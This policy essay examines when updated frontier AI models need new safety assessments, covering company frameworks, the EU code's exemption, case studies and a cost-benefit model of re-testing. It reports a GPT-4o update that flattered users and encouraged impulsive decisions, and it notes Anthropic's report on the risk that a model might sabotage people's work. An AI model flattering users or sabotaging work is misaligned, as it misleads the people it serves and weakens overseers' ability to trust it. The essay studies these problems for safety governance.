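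The 2025 framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address. This includes a small update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. OpenAI can notice such a gain only if it tests updates it expects to be harmless, so the rule depends on the automated tests.

OpenAI is rewriting the framework that contains these rules. In November 2026, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for each stage of a model's life. Researchers work on models in isolated environments, the company tests a model's alignment and monitors it closely when staff begin to use it, and further protections against misuse and misalignment apply on public release. Testing before internal use matters for updates too, because a model can cause harm inside the company before customers have access.

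The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for another risk assessment when a later version of a released model has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Like the rules at Anthropic and OpenAI, it lets the company decide how large an increase must be to require a new assessment.

Practical problems explain the move away from numbers. Anthropic (2026), a record of changes to the policy, includes a review of the first year, published in October 2024. One round of evaluations finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic reported that the delay allowed better elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. Some evaluations also left out basic techniques such as choosing the best of several attempts. The policy required tests to show that a model was a sixfold increase in scale below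 the danger threshold. In one domain, the tests were not designed to show this, because the available techniques could not support confident predictions.

The review shows that breaches of a numerical rule are easy to identify. Anyone can check whether a company missed a three-month deadline, but it is hard to prove that a company was wrong to say a model was not "significantly" more capable. The review also shows that a precise number is of little use if the company cannot measure it. Setting a fixed deadline for full tests, while using judgement to decide what to test sooner, keeps the most enforceable part of the old rules.

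### Updates that put the rules to the test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, about two and a half months after Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's policy at the time still used the old triggers for effective compute and accumulated improvements, and the company judged that the new model met neither. It ran some of its tests for dangerous capabilities anyway and released the model with the same level of safeguards as Opus 4.

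The score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing 500 software problems, rose only slightly, from 72.5 to 74.5 per cent. If about 10 per cent of the answers changed, the 95 per cent interval for the gain would run from −0.8 to 4.8 points, so that test alone could not establish that the new model was better. It also does not cover biology, so the voluntary tests were valuable. Running them was a better way to justify a lighter assessment than relying only on the amount of compute and the time since the last evaluation.

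Opus 4.1 also shows how the EU code's exemption might work. Because Opus 4 was on the market before the code came out, it could serve as a safe reference model without going through the code's assessment, unless there were other reasons to think its risks were unacceptable. To qualify for the exemption, Opus 4.1 would need suitable benchmark scores for each risk, including dangerous skills, and no known change that materially raised the risk.

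In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work. It had already promised such a report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. This is a sensible way to handle a borderline result, because the developer can do the extra analysis without proving that the model has crossed the threshold.

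Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7 took some dangerous-capability scores from the best of several internal snapshots. The EU code treats a model's systemic risk as coming from all its relevant versions together, including the most advanced, the most widely used, and those with few or no safeguards, so using the highest score makes sense for assessing that risk. But when developers compare one model with another, the code uses "model" to mean a single version. Scores taken from several snapshots are a poor reference for that comparison, because a later update might look harmless only when compared with a combination of abilities that no single version had.

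The best-known change that tests missed was excessive flattery, which has little to do with dangerous capabilities. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In May, the company reported that its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had given good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve the release measured flattery. One likely contributor was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check.

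OpenAI had tested the update, so a rule that only required new tests would not have prevented the problem. A trigger based on compute or capability would not have prevented it either. The code's list of material changes includes propensities, but it applies only to systemic risks, and it is doubtful whether flattery of this kind would qualify. OpenAI later promised to test for flattery and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when the numerical results look good. Giving experienced testers the power to delay an update usefully complements fixed benchmarks, because testers may notice a change that nobody thought to measure.

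### Weighing the cost of re-testing

A new test is worth running if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost. Let p be the chance that an update is dangerous, s the chance that the test detects this, H the cost of the harm that follows if nobody does, and c the cost of the test. The test is worthwhile if

p × s × H > c

As an invented example, suppose a full assessment costs $1 million and detects 80 per cent of dangerous updates, and a missed one causes $1 billion of harm. The assessment is worthwhile if the chance that an update is dangerous is above 1 in 800. If only one update in 5,000 is dangerous, each $1 million assessment would prevent an average of $160,000 of harm.

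A quick automated check can make the full assessment worth its cost by limiting it to flagged updates. Suppose the check costs $10,000, flags 40 per cent of dangerous updates and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. A flag then raises the chance that an update is dangerous to about 1 in 630, which is enough to justify the full assessment. Running the quick check on every update and the full assessment only on flagged ones would cost about $60,000 per update on average and prevent about $64,000 of harm.

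| Policy for each update | Average cost | Average harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Full assessment every time | $1,000,000 | $160,000 |
| Quick check, then full assessment if flagged | $60,000 | $64,000 |

This example supports the code's combination of lighter and full tests. The periodic full assessment is necessary because the quick check here misses most dangerous updates. Some updates should go straight to a full assessment. For example, if Larch's developer knows it has trained the model on virology, the chance that the update is dangerous is much higher than 1 in 5,000 before anyone runs a test.

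The developer may reach a different answer if it pays for the tests while other people suffer most of the harm. If a missed change would cost the developer only $50 million, the two-step policy would save it an average of $3,200 per update, far less than the $60,000 cost. The developer would then have a financial reason to call the change immaterial, which is the main argument against leaving the decision entirely to developers, even when they act in good faith. CSET notes that signatories to the EU code have to publish summaries of their reports only under limited conditions. This makes the problem worse, because outsiders often can't check how a developer reached its decision.

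Besides costing money, testing delays improvements, including security fixes, and Anthropic's experience suggests that very frequent deadlines can produce worse evaluations. Developers can reduce these problems by reusing results that still apply and keeping automated tests ready to run. For an urgent security fix, they could release the update to a small group of users while the remaining tests finish, although the EU code would still require any full assessment to be done before that release.

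Monitoring a model in use can catch some of what the tests miss, but it also takes a lot of compute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Monitoring also finds problems only after they have begun, so it is most useful when the developer can quickly withdraw the update. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update quickly because the model ran on the company's own servers. A developer that publishes an updated model's weights cannot withdraw them, so it should accept a much smaller chance of a missed change and do the full assessment before release.
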